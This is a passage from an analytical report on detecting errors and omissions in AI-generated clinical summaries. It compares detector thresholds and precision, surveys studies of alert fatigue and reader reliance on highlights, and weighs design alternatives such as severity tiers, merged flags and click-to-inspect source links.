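| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 17.1 | 100% | 6% |

The inference model raised more than four times as many flags as GPT-5-mini but caught fewer errors. Its precision was 8%, barely above the 6% expected from checking sentences at random. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, met the cap by flagging every sentence, which doesn't help clinicians decide where to look. All four detectors met the same safety requirement, within sampling error, so a vendor could promise to miss errors in no more than 15% of summaries whether its detector shows clinicians two flags or 17.

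GPT-5-mini's results may be inflated because a model from the same family supplied the correct answers. If both models miss the same errors, the test would miss them too. But Gemini, which comes from a different company, needed almost as few flags, so overlap between the two related models probably explains little of the gap between the large language models and the other detectors.

A detector's default threshold can flag too many sentences in one type of document and too few in another. At the default of 0.5, the inference model flagged 58% of radiology sentences, more than it needed to, and resetting the threshold reduced this to 40%. On visit notes, the same threshold flagged too few sentences, and the share had to rise from 43% to 48%. Even for GPT-5-mini, the threshold that met the cap ranged from 0.5 for radiology reports to 0.8 for discharge summaries. A designer needs labelled summaries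 from the same setting to know which way to move the threshold.

### What a tighter cap costs

A tighter cap on missed errors requires a looser threshold, which produces more flags. One can estimate how many more by comparing CARE's thresholds with a simpler rule that Bedi and colleagues also tried, a majority vote among the five labels.

| | Sentences flagged | Summaries with a missed error |
|---|---:|---:|
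| Visit notes, majority vote | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| Visit notes, CARE threshold | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Hospital courses, majority vote | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Hospital courses, CARE threshold | 13.5% | 12.5% |

For every 100 visit notes, CARE's threshold adds about 54 flags and reduces the number of notes with a missed error by about six, or nine extra flags for each note no longer missing an error. For hospital courses, the figure is about ten. If each of the summaries that improved had only one missed error before, roughly one in nine or ten of the added flags was correct, compared with 28% of all flags in visit notes and 39% in hospital courses. The general-knowledge answers showed the same pattern, with each loosening of the threshold adding flags that were less often correct than those added before.

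The number of flags rises steeply as the threshold nears the top of the support scale. In the tennis player's note, 27 of the 33 sentences had a perfect support score of 1. If one of those 27 had been wrong, CARE could have flagged it only by flagging all 33 sentences.

A designer could limit the share of flags that are false instead of limiting missed errors. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes a method for choosing which patients need immediate clinical action while limiting the share of those choices that are wrong. Applied to summaries, such a rule would set a minimum precision, and recall would depend on the detector's quality. Which limit is better depends partly on whether extra flags make clinicians less attentive.

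### Accurate flags that are too many to read

CARE's omission flags, which mark important source sentences that seem to be missing from the summary, have the opposite problem in long records. Checking whether the summary already covers a sentence does save a lot of reading. In visit notes, CARE marked 29% of source sentences, but it would have had to mark 57% based on importance alone.

The cap for omissions limits the average share that go unmarked to 15%, whereas under the cap for unsupported sentences, a summary fails if it has even one missed error. Bedi and colleagues also required 95% confidence that the omission cap would hold. Depending on the type of document, meeting that requirement took 1.08 to 2.51 times as many flags as searching for the pair of thresholds with the fewest flags and no guarantee. The increase was largest for short documents.

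The precision formula gives very different results for the shortest and longest records:

| | Radiology reports | Discharge records |
|---|---:|---:|
| Source sentences that are omissions | 9.3% | 61% |
| Source sentences flagged | 26.4% | 65.7% |
| Flags per document | 2.1 | 236 |
| Recall | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Precision (calculated) | 32% | 84% |

The discharge flags have far higher precision, but a clinician who read all 236 would read about two-thirds of the record that the summary was supposed to replace. About 19% of the flagged sentences repeat something already flagged, because clinicians copy text from one note to the next, but removing the repeats would still leave about 190. About 20 omissions per record would have no flag.

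A better detector would hardly shorten the list of flags, because even a perfect one would flag about 219 omissions per record, given an average of 359 sentences and a base rate of 61%. A stricter threshold would shorten the list only by hiding real omissions. If CARE showed just 20 flags and all were correct, its recall would be 9%. Most of the 219 omissions must be material that any 36-sentence summary would leave out.

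Omission flags don't typically have high precision either. The team's small study with clinicians used an earlier version of CARE on visit notes and hospital courses, and only about 18% of its omission flags agreed with the GPT-5 labels.

Imprecise flags and excessive flags therefore need different remedies. The red flags on radiology reports are mostly wrong, but there is only about one false flag per report, and a detector with finer scores could probably remove some of these. The omission flags on discharge records are mostly right but too numerous, and the remedy is a narrower definition of what a summary must include. The discharge flags would rank first on accuracy alone but last on workload alone.

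UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)* describes a trial of a system that checks AI-written care plans for primary care patients against medical evidence and flags safety hazards. The trial's two main outcomes are the accuracy of the flags and the burden they place on clinicians, including how often clinicians accept them. The trial defines accuracy as sensitivity and specificity (the share of safe items that the system correctly leaves alone). Readers can't calculate the share of flags that are correct from these two measures unless the trial also reports how common the hazards are.

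## How readers treat flagged and unflagged sentences

Flagging an error helps the patient only if the clinician looks at the sentence, recognizes the error and corrects it. Bedi and colleagues ran a small study of clinicians doing this with CARE. Experiments with translators, writers, students and the general public answer some of the questions it leaves open.

### Clinicians who reviewed summaries with CARE

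Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each review 25 documents, a mix of visit notes and hospital courses. Each clinician saw CARE's flags on a randomly chosen subset of the documents. The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary. In the 37 reviews with flags, CARE marked an average of about 25 source sentences as possible omissions and also flagged summary sentences that seemed unsupported.

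| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The first row, the study's main outcome, counts an omission as covered if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician never looked at the flag. The flags alone covered 56.7% of omissions. If clinicians had ignored every flag and found half of the remaining omissions, the same share they found in reviews without flags, coverage would still have reached about 78.5%, enough to account for nearly the whole increase.

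The second row is more informative because it counts only what the clinicians highlighted themselves. The share they highlighted rose by 9.9 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). One clinician went from 70% to 71%, while the other two gained 13 points each. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, with flags on the screen, clinicians highlighted about two-thirds of the omissions CARE had flagged and about half of those it had missed. They therefore seem to have searched the unflagged text as well as they did without flags. The gap may be partly because CARE caught the more obvious omissions.

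Clinicians highlighted 52.2% of the sentences that CARE flagged as omissions, although only 18% of those flags matched the GPT-5 labels. They may have followed the flags too readily, or GPT-5 may have had a narrower definition of an omission. In reviews without flags, only 15% of the clinicians' own highlights matched the labels, which supports the second explanation. Clinicians also made about 33 highlights per review with or without flags, and they would probably have made more with flags if they had simply added whatever CARE suggested.

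The flags had no visible effect on whether clinicians changed unsupported sentences. When CARE was on, clinicians removed or rewrote 51% of the unsupported sentences it flagged and 58% of those it missed. The flags therefore can't explain why clinicians changed more unsupported sentences with CARE than without it. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would change flagged and unflagged sentences alike.

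The flags did not clearly improve the finished summaries either. Editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points in both groups, but this estimate comes from GPT-5's relabelling of 70 edited versions, and no clinician scored the final text.

Clinicians left about half of the correctly flagged errors in place, but the 51% figure does not show whether flag fatigue was the reason. Fatigue is a decline in response over time, and Bedi and colleagues do not compare early reviews with late ones. Clinicians may have disagreed with the label or thought the error harmless from the first document onwards. The study also did not log the response to each flag, so nobody can tell which flags the clinicians checked.

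The absence of an obvious problem is equally weak evidence that fatigue won't develop. Each of the three clinicians saw flags in about 12 reviews, or roughly 300 omission flags over two sessions. By comparison, the typical clinician in the New York study received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and the response to UCLA's depression alert took many months to fall. The three clinicians also spent 11 minutes on each summary, and few working clinicians could spare the nearly two hours that ten summaries would take at that pace.

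### Experiments that changed the marks

An ideal experiment would give readers the same text and vary the number of flags separately from their accuracy. Experiments that vary only the number are hard to find, but a study of professional translators comes close to isolating the effect of accuracy.

Translators often correct a machine's draft with the original beside it, much as a clinician checks a summary against the record. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, on the translation model's uncertainty, or on an "oracle", which marked the words that at least two of three other translators had changed. The highlights covered 12% to 20% of the text.

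The oracle highlights were the most accurate, but translators did not value them more. They generally rated all three kinds as fairly accurate and not very useful, and only one of those who worked with oracle highlights said that the highlights made editing faster. Several complained about false marks, and one called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Yet translators with highlights fixed 16% to 20% more of the 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, though most did not notice this benefit. Complaints about flags therefore don't reliably show whether the flags work.

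Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested warning marks that were rare and accurate. Twenty-six film-makers, journalists and other creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI system that quoted research documents. In one 20-minute task, coloured underlines showed how well each quotation matched its source, with green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 scored low enough for yellow or red, and 79 of those (94%) were wrong.

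Participants noticed these marks. Those who moved the cursor over both kinds of quotation did so 3.2 times per low-confidence quotation and 0.9 times per high-confidence one. But noticing a mark did not reliably lead them to check the source. Participants opened source documents an average of 2.6 times with the underlines and 1.8 times without them, a difference that could easily be chance. High precision may be necessary for people to keep checking, but it wasn't enough to make everyone check, since nine of the 26 never opened a source in the task with underlines, even though one click took them to the quoted passage.

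Designers can also choose whether to mark only the doubtful parts or colour everything. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company a short answer about Beyoncé's films, about half of it wrong. One design coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green according to how well the source supported it, and another coloured only phrases with a support score below 0.5. Participants rated, out of seven, their trust in the system and how easily they could judge the answer's accuracy.

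| Design | Trust | Ease of judging accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No marks | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Only doubtful phrases marked | 3.22 | 4.53 |
| Every phrase marked | 3.31 | 4.74 |

Participants preferred the version with every phrase marked, but the two marked designs did not differ significantly in trust or ease. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) added a second experiment with different questions, bringing the total to 208 participants, and found the same preference.

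These ratings provide little evidence about how many flags a summary should have. Nobody measured whether participants found more errors, and the researchers had assigned the scores by hand, so false flags were not a problem. An answer that is half wrong also has a balanced mix of red and green, whereas a clinical summary with 5% of its sentences wrong would be nearly all green. Its few red sentences might stand out more or less than they would if the rest of the page were plain.

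The order of the flags may matter as well as their number. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people long AI-written answers and a limited budget for checking them. Participants checked more efficiently and found the work less demanding when the system ranked and explained the doubtful points than when it only showed confidence cues. The explanations could account for some of this benefit, so the study does not isolate the effect of ranking.

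### When unflagged text looks checked

Designers who worry about alert fatigue will want fewer flags, but readers may assume that the software has checked every unflagged sentence. A stricter threshold for flagging makes this reliance problem worse because it leaves more of the errors unflagged.

In the example of 1,000 sentences with 50 errors, suppose a reader without flags would find half of the errors, or 25. That rate is close to the 47% of unsupported sentences that clinicians changed without CARE. With flags, the reader fixes 80% of the flagged errors. The table shows the results if the reader still finds half of the unflagged errors, and if the reader stops looking for them.

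| | Flagged errors | Unflagged errors | Fixed if the reader still checks unflagged text | Fixed if the reader skips it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Looser threshold, 120 flags | 40 | 10 | 37 | 32 |
| Stricter threshold, 60 flags | 30 | 20 | 34 | 24 |

At the looser threshold, a reader who skips unflagged text misses five errors they would otherwise have corrected. At the stricter threshold, they miss ten and correct fewer errors than they would with no flags, even though the flags are more precise and there are half as many to check.

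The Dutch half of the translation study suggests that this can happen to professionals. Translators who saw highlights changed about a third less text than those who didn't. Comparing how much of the same passages each group changed shows where the missing edits would have been. The figures for unmarked text are calculated from ratios that Sarti and colleagues published.

| Source of the highlights | Marked text changed, highlights shown | Marked text changed, highlights hidden | Unmarked text changed, highlights shown | Unmarked text changed, highlights hidden |
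|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oracle | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Model's uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Trained detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

The Dutch translators changed about as much of the marked text when the highlights were shown as when they were not. Almost all of the drop in edits was in unmarked text, where they made between a third and a half fewer changes. Some of the lost edits may have been matters of taste, so the drop does not prove that the translators missed errors.

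The Italian translators did the opposite. Those with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, and they also made more changes in unmarked passages. Each condition had only three translators per language, so individual differences could explain part of either pattern. Some translators said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence after noticing errors the highlights had missed. This is sensible when a detector misses many errors, but readers must first read enough unmarked text to notice a miss.

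CARE's clinicians did not show the Dutch pattern. They found about half of the unflagged omissions, about the same share as when they worked without flags, and they changed unflagged unsupported sentences slightly more often than flagged ones. However, the researchers had asked them to search the whole source for omissions, so they had less reason to treat unflagged text as safe than a doctor who wants to sign a note and see the next patient.

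Marks that indicate support can also mislead readers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge whether AI-written answers to maths and reading questions were correct, allowing two minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw coloured highlights linking statements in the answer to facts in the question, while others saw the same answers without highlights.

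Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for students without them. They accepted 84% of correct answers, compared with 79%, but also accepted 45% of wrong answers, compared with 28%. The highlights connected the answer to real facts, and students seem to have taken this as a sign that the reasoning was sound.

A test that reported only overall accuracy could hide the fact that highlights lead readers to accept more errors. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy whenever more than about 75% of answers are correct, because the gains on correct answers then outweigh the losses on wrong ones. If 95% were correct, as with sentences in many medical summaries, overall accuracy would rise by 4.5 percentage points even though readers would accept far more of the errors.

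The highlights in that study marked support, whereas CARE's red flags mark doubt, so the result applies most directly to designs that colour supported text green. It applies to unmarked text only if readers take the lack of a flag as a sign of support. A chatbot user interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) treated a label that way, taking "high confidence" to mean that the system had already verified its answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

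Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most carried an indicator of confidence or sources. Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of five, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the confidence label and the answer's actual correctness had almost the same small effect on ratings.

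Differences in trust between the types of indicator disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. Clinicians don't get that feedback after each summary, so the differences could persist in a clinic. Each indicator applied to a whole answer, and each person saw only one indicator, so the experiment can't show how people would read a page with a few marked sentences or how they would respond after months of use.

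Higher trust is also a poor goal for a designer. In *Hide or Highlight*, a study of 148 people, Do and Geyer (2025) found that removing doubtful content or making it vague led to more trust than highlighting it. A clinician can check a highlighted sentence but may never learn about one that the software removed. However, Warren and colleagues cite a study in which marking uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones.

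### Where the comparison with drug alerts breaks down

Some differences between flags and drug alerts should make clinicians more tolerant of flags, while others make flags easier to neglect. Few experiments have tested these differences directly, so the direction of each effect is mostly inferred.

A highlight does not interrupt the doctor as an interruptive alert does, so a false flag should be less irritating than a false alert. There is also no window to close out of habit, but a doctor can ignore a highlight without any effort. Physicians responded less over time to UCLA's depression alert, even though it did not interrupt them either.

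A clinician who is about to sign a discharge summary should check each sentence anyway, so a flag adds less work than an alert that interrupts another task. A false flag may only make the clinician spend longer on a sentence they would have read regardless. This advantage is smaller for omission flags, because the reader has to go back to the source, and it mostly disappears for summaries that nobody signs, such as Epic's chart summaries.

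However, checking a flag usually takes longer than answering an alert. A doctor who already knows that a patient tolerates both drugs can override an interaction alert at once. To check a flagged sentence, the doctor may have to search several notes, unless the software links to the right passage. This extra work makes doctors more likely to neglect flags, especially under pressure. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students mostly ignored the least accurate alarms once they had an extra task.

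Searching the record, however, often settles whether a flagged statement is correct. For example, a clinician can check whether the dose in the summary appears in the record, and finding a real error shows immediately that the flag was useful. An interaction alert warns of harm that may never happen, so a doctor who cancels an order because of one rarely learns whether the drug would have hurt the patient. Flags from a precise detector could therefore earn trust faster than precise alerts do, and false flags could lose it just as quickly.

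Repetition should also be less of a problem than with drug alerts, which often return for the same patient. Each flag on a new summary concerns a new sentence, so clinicians have to judge it separately. Repetition could still be a problem if a detector keeps flagging the same kind of harmless sentence, such as a routine instruction to book a follow-up visit. Clinicians would soon learn to skip those flags, and they would probably be right to.

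The stakes also vary more among unsupported sentences than among interaction alerts. Interaction alerts are at least meant to warn of a danger to the patient, but an unsupported sentence can be clinically minor, as were more than half of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found. A detector that flags minor and serious errors alike will produce many flags that are correct but not worth a clinician's time, so clinicians could start to ignore flags even when precision is high.

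Clinicians presumably accept a flag more readily than an interaction alert, because the flag marks a possible error in the software's writing, while the alert concerns a prescription they have just made. But a correct flag also exposes a fault in the summarizer. In the 2024 experiment by Do and colleagues, the 17 participants who had first rated the answer as accurate trusted the system less once the marks revealed its errors, while the 87 who already had doubts trusted it more. Clinicians who trust the summarizer less might read the whole summary more carefully, which would be useful, or they might rewrite it from scratch, in which case the summary and its flags would save them little time.

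Finally, a clinician who reads past a highlighted sentence may leave no record of ignoring the flag. Researchers used override logs, though flawed, to find out how often doctors dismiss alerts. Without a similar record for flags, clinicians have slightly less pressure to respond, and a hospital could have widespread flag fatigue without any change in its usage data.

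## Ways to cut flags without a stricter threshold

A stricter threshold removes flags on real errors along with false ones. Hospitals have tried other ways to reduce the burden of drug alerts, such as ranking them by severity, merging repeats, checking them against the patient's data and sending them to a pharmacist. A summary tool can also show the evidence for a sentence only when the clinician asks for it, or fix a doubtful sentence before anyone reads it. Each of these methods can hide a serious error in a different place.

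### Severity tiers

A tiered system interrupts the doctor only for more serious alerts, as in the Boston practices described earlier. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one hospital displayed alerts differently by severity. The two hospitals' systems produced 71,350 alerts in one year.

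| Share of alerts accepted | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---:|---:|
| All interaction alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% reflects a hard stop, which did not let the doctor continue with the order. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on these results, labels it that way and attributes the gap for moderate alerts to lower fatigue at the tiered hospital, where fewer alerts interrupted doctors. Lower fatigue may explain the gap, but so could many other differences between the hospitals. Doctors at the untiered hospital accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones. They were evidently judging severity for themselves, so tiers may add less than the table suggests.

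Later evidence is mixed. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling, 2022) lists three studies in which acceptance rose with tiers or with severity. One only observed that doctors accepted severe alerts more often, and another counted only 90 to 200 alerts. In the third, a hospital changed its tiers, the look of its alerts, the way it tailored them and the time windows for checking drugs, all at once. Doctors became four times as likely to accept an alert when prescribing, even though the number of alerts rose from 1,087 to 2,630 over equal periods, but it is unclear how much the tiers contributed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

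Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) reviewed 39 articles in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* and found that tiers were among the most common design features but did not clearly raise acceptance. They excluded hard stops, the main source of distortion in the two-hospital comparison. However, they compared tiers with other features only by eye, from a plot. They also had to exclude studies that counted only clicks in the alert window. In three studies that measured acceptance both by clicks and by searching the chart for a later change, the chart method gave rates about twice as high.

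Tiered flags would mark a doubtful drug dose prominently and a doubtful visit date faintly. The table compares tiers with the stricter threshold in the earlier example, which cut the flags from 120, with 40 correct, to 60, with 30 correct. It assumes that half of the 120 flagged statements would be serious if wrong, slightly more than the 44% of hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found could change a patient's care.

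| Design | Prominent flags | Serious errors among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| All flags look alike | 120 | 20 |
| Stricter threshold | 60 | 15 |
| Tiers, with 90% of statements ranked correctly | 60 | 18 |
| Tiers, with 75% of statements ranked correctly | 60 | 15 |

If the ranking is good, tiers draw attention to more of the serious errors than a stricter threshold does. But they do not make the prominent flags more accurate. A third of those flags are correct, the same share as before, compared with half under the stricter threshold. Clinicians who discount flags because most are false would therefore have no reason to trust the top tier more.

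The main danger is that a serious error will be ranked as minor. If 90% of statements are ranked correctly, two of the 20 serious errors get only a faint mark. A faint mark could be worse than none, because the clinician would take it as a sign that the sentence matters little. A junior doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* made a similar inference about alerts: "if it was so important, you couldn't click x, right?"

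Experience with drug alerts suggests that such mistakes would be common. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) note in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* that there are no uniform criteria for severity. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* found that commercial databases disagree widely about which interactions are major. Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015) report in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* that an expert panel at one medical centre lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent alerts.

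Summary errors have no established severity scale. Bedi and colleagues could have weighted errors by severity in CARE but did not, because their data had no clinically validated weights. Clinicians also disagree about what is important. When two clinicians marked the important omissions in the same 15 visit notes, CARE missed an average of 6.7% of the omissions one clinician marked and 21.0% of those the other marked.

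Ranking statements by type would be simpler, but it fails in predictable cases. A rule that ranks doses above dates would treat the date of a patient's last blood-thinner tablet as minor, although that date can determine whether an operation is safe. A designer can reduce this risk by putting every uncertain case in the top tier, but this increases the number of prominent flags.

### One flag for a repeated error

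If a model invents a diagnosis, the same mistake may appear in the history, the assessment and the plan. Flagging each sentence separately means the clinician has to check one fact three times. Ancker and colleagues found in New York that clinicians pay little attention to repeated drug alerts. One of the Australian doctors compared constant repetition to the boy who cried wolf.

The best figures on repeats are for CARE's omission flags on long discharge records. About 19% of those flags repeated something already flagged. Bedi and colleagues found that about 20% of source sentences in these records repeated earlier content from the same hospital stay, and 484 of the 500 stays had at least one repeat.

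Merging repeated flags would not weaken CARE's cap on missed omissions, because every flagged fact would still appear on the screen once. No other method described here removes flags with so little downside. The reduction would probably be smaller for red flags on the summary itself, since a 36-sentence summary has less room for repetition than a record ten times as long.

Combining repeated flags can hide errors if the test for a repeat is too loose. Bedi and colleagues divided the number of words two sentences share by the number of different words in both, and treated a result of 0.8 or more as a match. By that rule, "patient takes warfarin 5 mg by mouth daily at night" matches the same sentence with 2 mg, because they share nine words out of eleven (0.82). A display that used this rule would combine the two doses into one flag and hide a discrepancy that needs checking. Numbers, drug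 names and words such as "no" and "left" should therefore have to match exactly.

Merged flags also need to list every affected sentence. Otherwise, a clinician may correct a wrong diagnosis in the history and sign a summary that still has it in the plan.

### Using the patient's data

Many false alerts come from rules that use too little information about the patient. At the Leuven hospital that Van De Sijpe and colleagues studied, half of all alerts were about blood thinners. A rule that compared the actual dosing times could have removed most of these alerts without hiding a real danger.

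St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in the United States made changes of this kind, including linking its interaction alerts to laboratory results. According to The People's Pharmacy, the project refined 47% of the interaction alerts and reduced their number by 40%, and attending physicians saw up to 82% fewer. Two "patient safety events" occurred during the study, but it is unclear whether they harmed anyone or how many such events had occurred before, so the results don't establish that the suppression was safe. A group of doctors, pharmacists and other staff still meets regularly to evaluate the alerts, according to Medical Xpress' *Customized drug interaction alerts address alert fatigue, protect patients* (2019). Rules that suppress warnings need this regular review because drugs and practices change.

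A laboratory value can be used to decide whether an alert appears, or it can be printed inside the alert. Bittmann and colleagues describe a six-month randomized trial of the second approach in primary care, with 2,140 interaction alerts. Doctors were less likely to accept alerts that displayed potassium levels associated with hyperkalaemia, a dangerous excess of potassium, which is the opposite of what the designers would have wanted. Adding information to flags in patient summaries may likewise help clinicians less than using that information to remove false flags.

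A summary checker could compare statements with laboratory results and the medication list as well as the notes. If a summary states that potassium was normal at discharge and the notes do not mention it, a checker that reads only the notes would flag the sentence. One that also reads the laboratory results could find a normal value and clear the flag, or find an abnormal value and raise a more convincing one. This lowers the false-flag rate without lowering recall, as long as the data are right. But if the medication list is out of date, a wrong dose in the summary may match a wrong dose in the list, and the checker would clear a correct flag.

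Any filter that hides flags also changes how many errors the system misses. Bedi and colleagues set an importance threshold for omissions to meet their 15% cap, then added a filter to remove sentences the summary seemed to cover, without testing the two together. The average share of omissions left unflagged rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on document type. A hospital that adds suppression rules to a tested detector should therefore test the combination on labelled summaries.

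### Choosing the moment and the reader

A correct alert can fail because it appears when the doctor is doing something else. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart. One said that they open a chart with a specific goal, and updating the patient's resuscitation plan is not a priority at that moment. Others described more fatigue at the start of a shift, when they did not yet know enough to respond, and during night shifts, when they covered several wards.

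Some alerts came at a better time. One doctor was "always very grateful" for alerts about discharge medicines, because a mistake could be disastrous and the doctor would be legally responsible. The doctors objected to alerts that were irrelevant or repetitive, or that came several at once, and rarely blamed the total number on its own. The interviews cannot show how much responses would improve with better timing, because they rely on the recollections of 20 people and the researchers had no usage logs to compare them with.

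The natural time to show most flags on a discharge summary is when the doctor edits the draft, and a flag on a dose could appear again when the doctor writes the prescription. But if flags are held back until the edit, a doctor who reads the unmarked summary on the morning round may act on a wrong statement hours before its flag appears. A summary that helps a clinician prepare for a visit has no later signing step, so its flags have to be there from the start.

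A system can also send alerts to someone other than the prescriber, such as a pharmacist. Hussain and colleagues found that prescribers accepted 39% of the advice that interrupted them in a pop-up window and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. The comparison covered 15 pop-up systems and seven alternatives, four of which sent alerts to pharmacists. Hussain and colleagues concluded that matching alerts to clinical roles was the only alternative that seemed to raise acceptance.

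Doctors may accept advice more often from a pharmacist because the advice is better, not because they pay more attention to the same advice. A pharmacist who receives the alerts can discard irrelevant ones and contact the doctor about the rest. Hussain and colleagues suggest this filtering as one explanation and the politeness of a human adviser as another.

This kind of filtering takes work. In Leuven, pharmacists reviewed about 32 overridden alerts for every recommendation they made. A hospital could have a pharmacist check the flags on medicines before the summary reaches the doctor, but there would be just as many false flags, and the pharmacist would spend time on them instead of the doctor. If no pharmacist were available at night, the summary would have to wait or go out unchecked.

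Sending flags to a whole team is riskier still. The Australian doctors gave shared alerts low priority, and one said, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". Each flag therefore needs one named person to deal with it, and the doctor who signs needs to see which flags are still open.

### Showing the source on demand

A summary can also let clinicians look up the source of any sentence they doubt, instead of showing permanent marks. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested this kind of design with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians. Clicking any summary sentence opened the original note beside it, scrolled to the matching sentence and highlighted it.

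The participants gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. Of the 46, 22 were very likely to recommend it, while six were not. They said that the lack of permanent citation marks or confidence scores let them read without interruption, and that they wanted to verify only important or surprising statements.

None of this shows that they would catch more errors. Each person spent about half an hour with summaries of two invented patient charts, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone found a mistake or how long a check took. Pulpo and Hartman founded and work for the company that makes the product, and all three authors own shares in it.

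Because this design flags no sentences, false flags can't wear clinicians down, and no sentence looks safer for lacking a flag. But it works only if the clinician suspects the right sentence. An invented detail that fits the rest of the story, such as the false reason for the metformin increase, looks neither important nor surprising. Some clinicians may never click, like the nine people in the storytelling experiment who opened no sources. The design also can't catch omissions, because there is no sentence to click.

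The link can also mislead. The software links each summary sentence to the source sentence it scores as closest in meaning. A summary sentence with the wrong dose would probably still score well, because the rest of it matches the source. A clinician who clicks the link would see the right dose, but one who doesn't might be reassured just because a link is there. The interface also shows only one source sentence, even when the summary sentence combines several, so the clinician may see evidence for only part of a claim. Links on every sentence would therefore work better as a quick way to check a flag than as a replacement for flags.

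### Correcting or deleting sentences before display

The software could also delete a suspect sentence, or have a model rewrite it from the source, instead of flagging it. Clinicians would then have no flags to review.

Deleting flagged sentences makes the remaining text more accurate. In the example with 1,000 sentences and 50 errors, deleting all 120 flagged sentences leaves 880 with ten errors, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.1%. But it also deletes 80 correct sentences, and if any of those were important, the reader cannot see that they are missing. In the discharge summaries from the CARE study, deletion would remove about eight of every 36 sentences, and five of those eight would be correct.

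Withholding the whole summary when it contains a doubtful sentence is even more wasteful. Bedi and colleagues set two such rules to meet the same cap on missed errors as CARE. The rules rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, depending on the rule and the type of document, and many of the rejected summaries had no unsupported sentences. CARE therefore flags sentences and leaves the draft intact.

Rewriting keeps the content, but the result depends heavily on how often the model damages a correct sentence. Suppose it repairs 36 of the 40 flagged errors and spoils four of the 80 correct sentences flagged by mistake. That leaves 18 errors, including the ten the detector missed. A clinician who fixes 80% of the flagged errors and ignores unflagged text also leaves 18, after checking 120 flags. If the model spoils 16 correct sentences instead of four, 30 errors remain. These rates are invented, and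 a hospital would have to measure them on its own summaries.

Even a good rewriter removes a potentially useful warning. A doubtful statement sometimes reflects a real conflict in the record, such as two notes with different doses. A model that picks one dose and states it confidently hides the conflict from the person best placed to resolve it. Readers may also trust the result too much, as the experiment by Do and Geyer suggests.

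Automatic correction is safest when the record allows only one answer, such as when the summary gives a dose that differs from the patient's single, recently confirmed order. If the record has two possible answers, the sentence still needs a flag. The software should log each change along with the original wording, so that staff can check a sample of corrections to see how often the model made a correct sentence wrong.

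## Choosing a threshold when extra flags may lower attention

Merging repeats and checking statements against the patient's data will remove some flags, but a designer still has to decide how doubtful a sentence must be to get one. The best threshold depends on whether the designer most wants to limit missed errors, wasted effort or the number of flags, and on whether each extra flag makes clinicians less attentive to the others.

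An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a detector finds five doubtful sentences in a summary, with chances of being wrong of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Assume that these chances are accurate, that the errors are independent and that the rest of the summary is correct. On average, 1.6 of the five sentences are wrong.

### Three rules and when each works best

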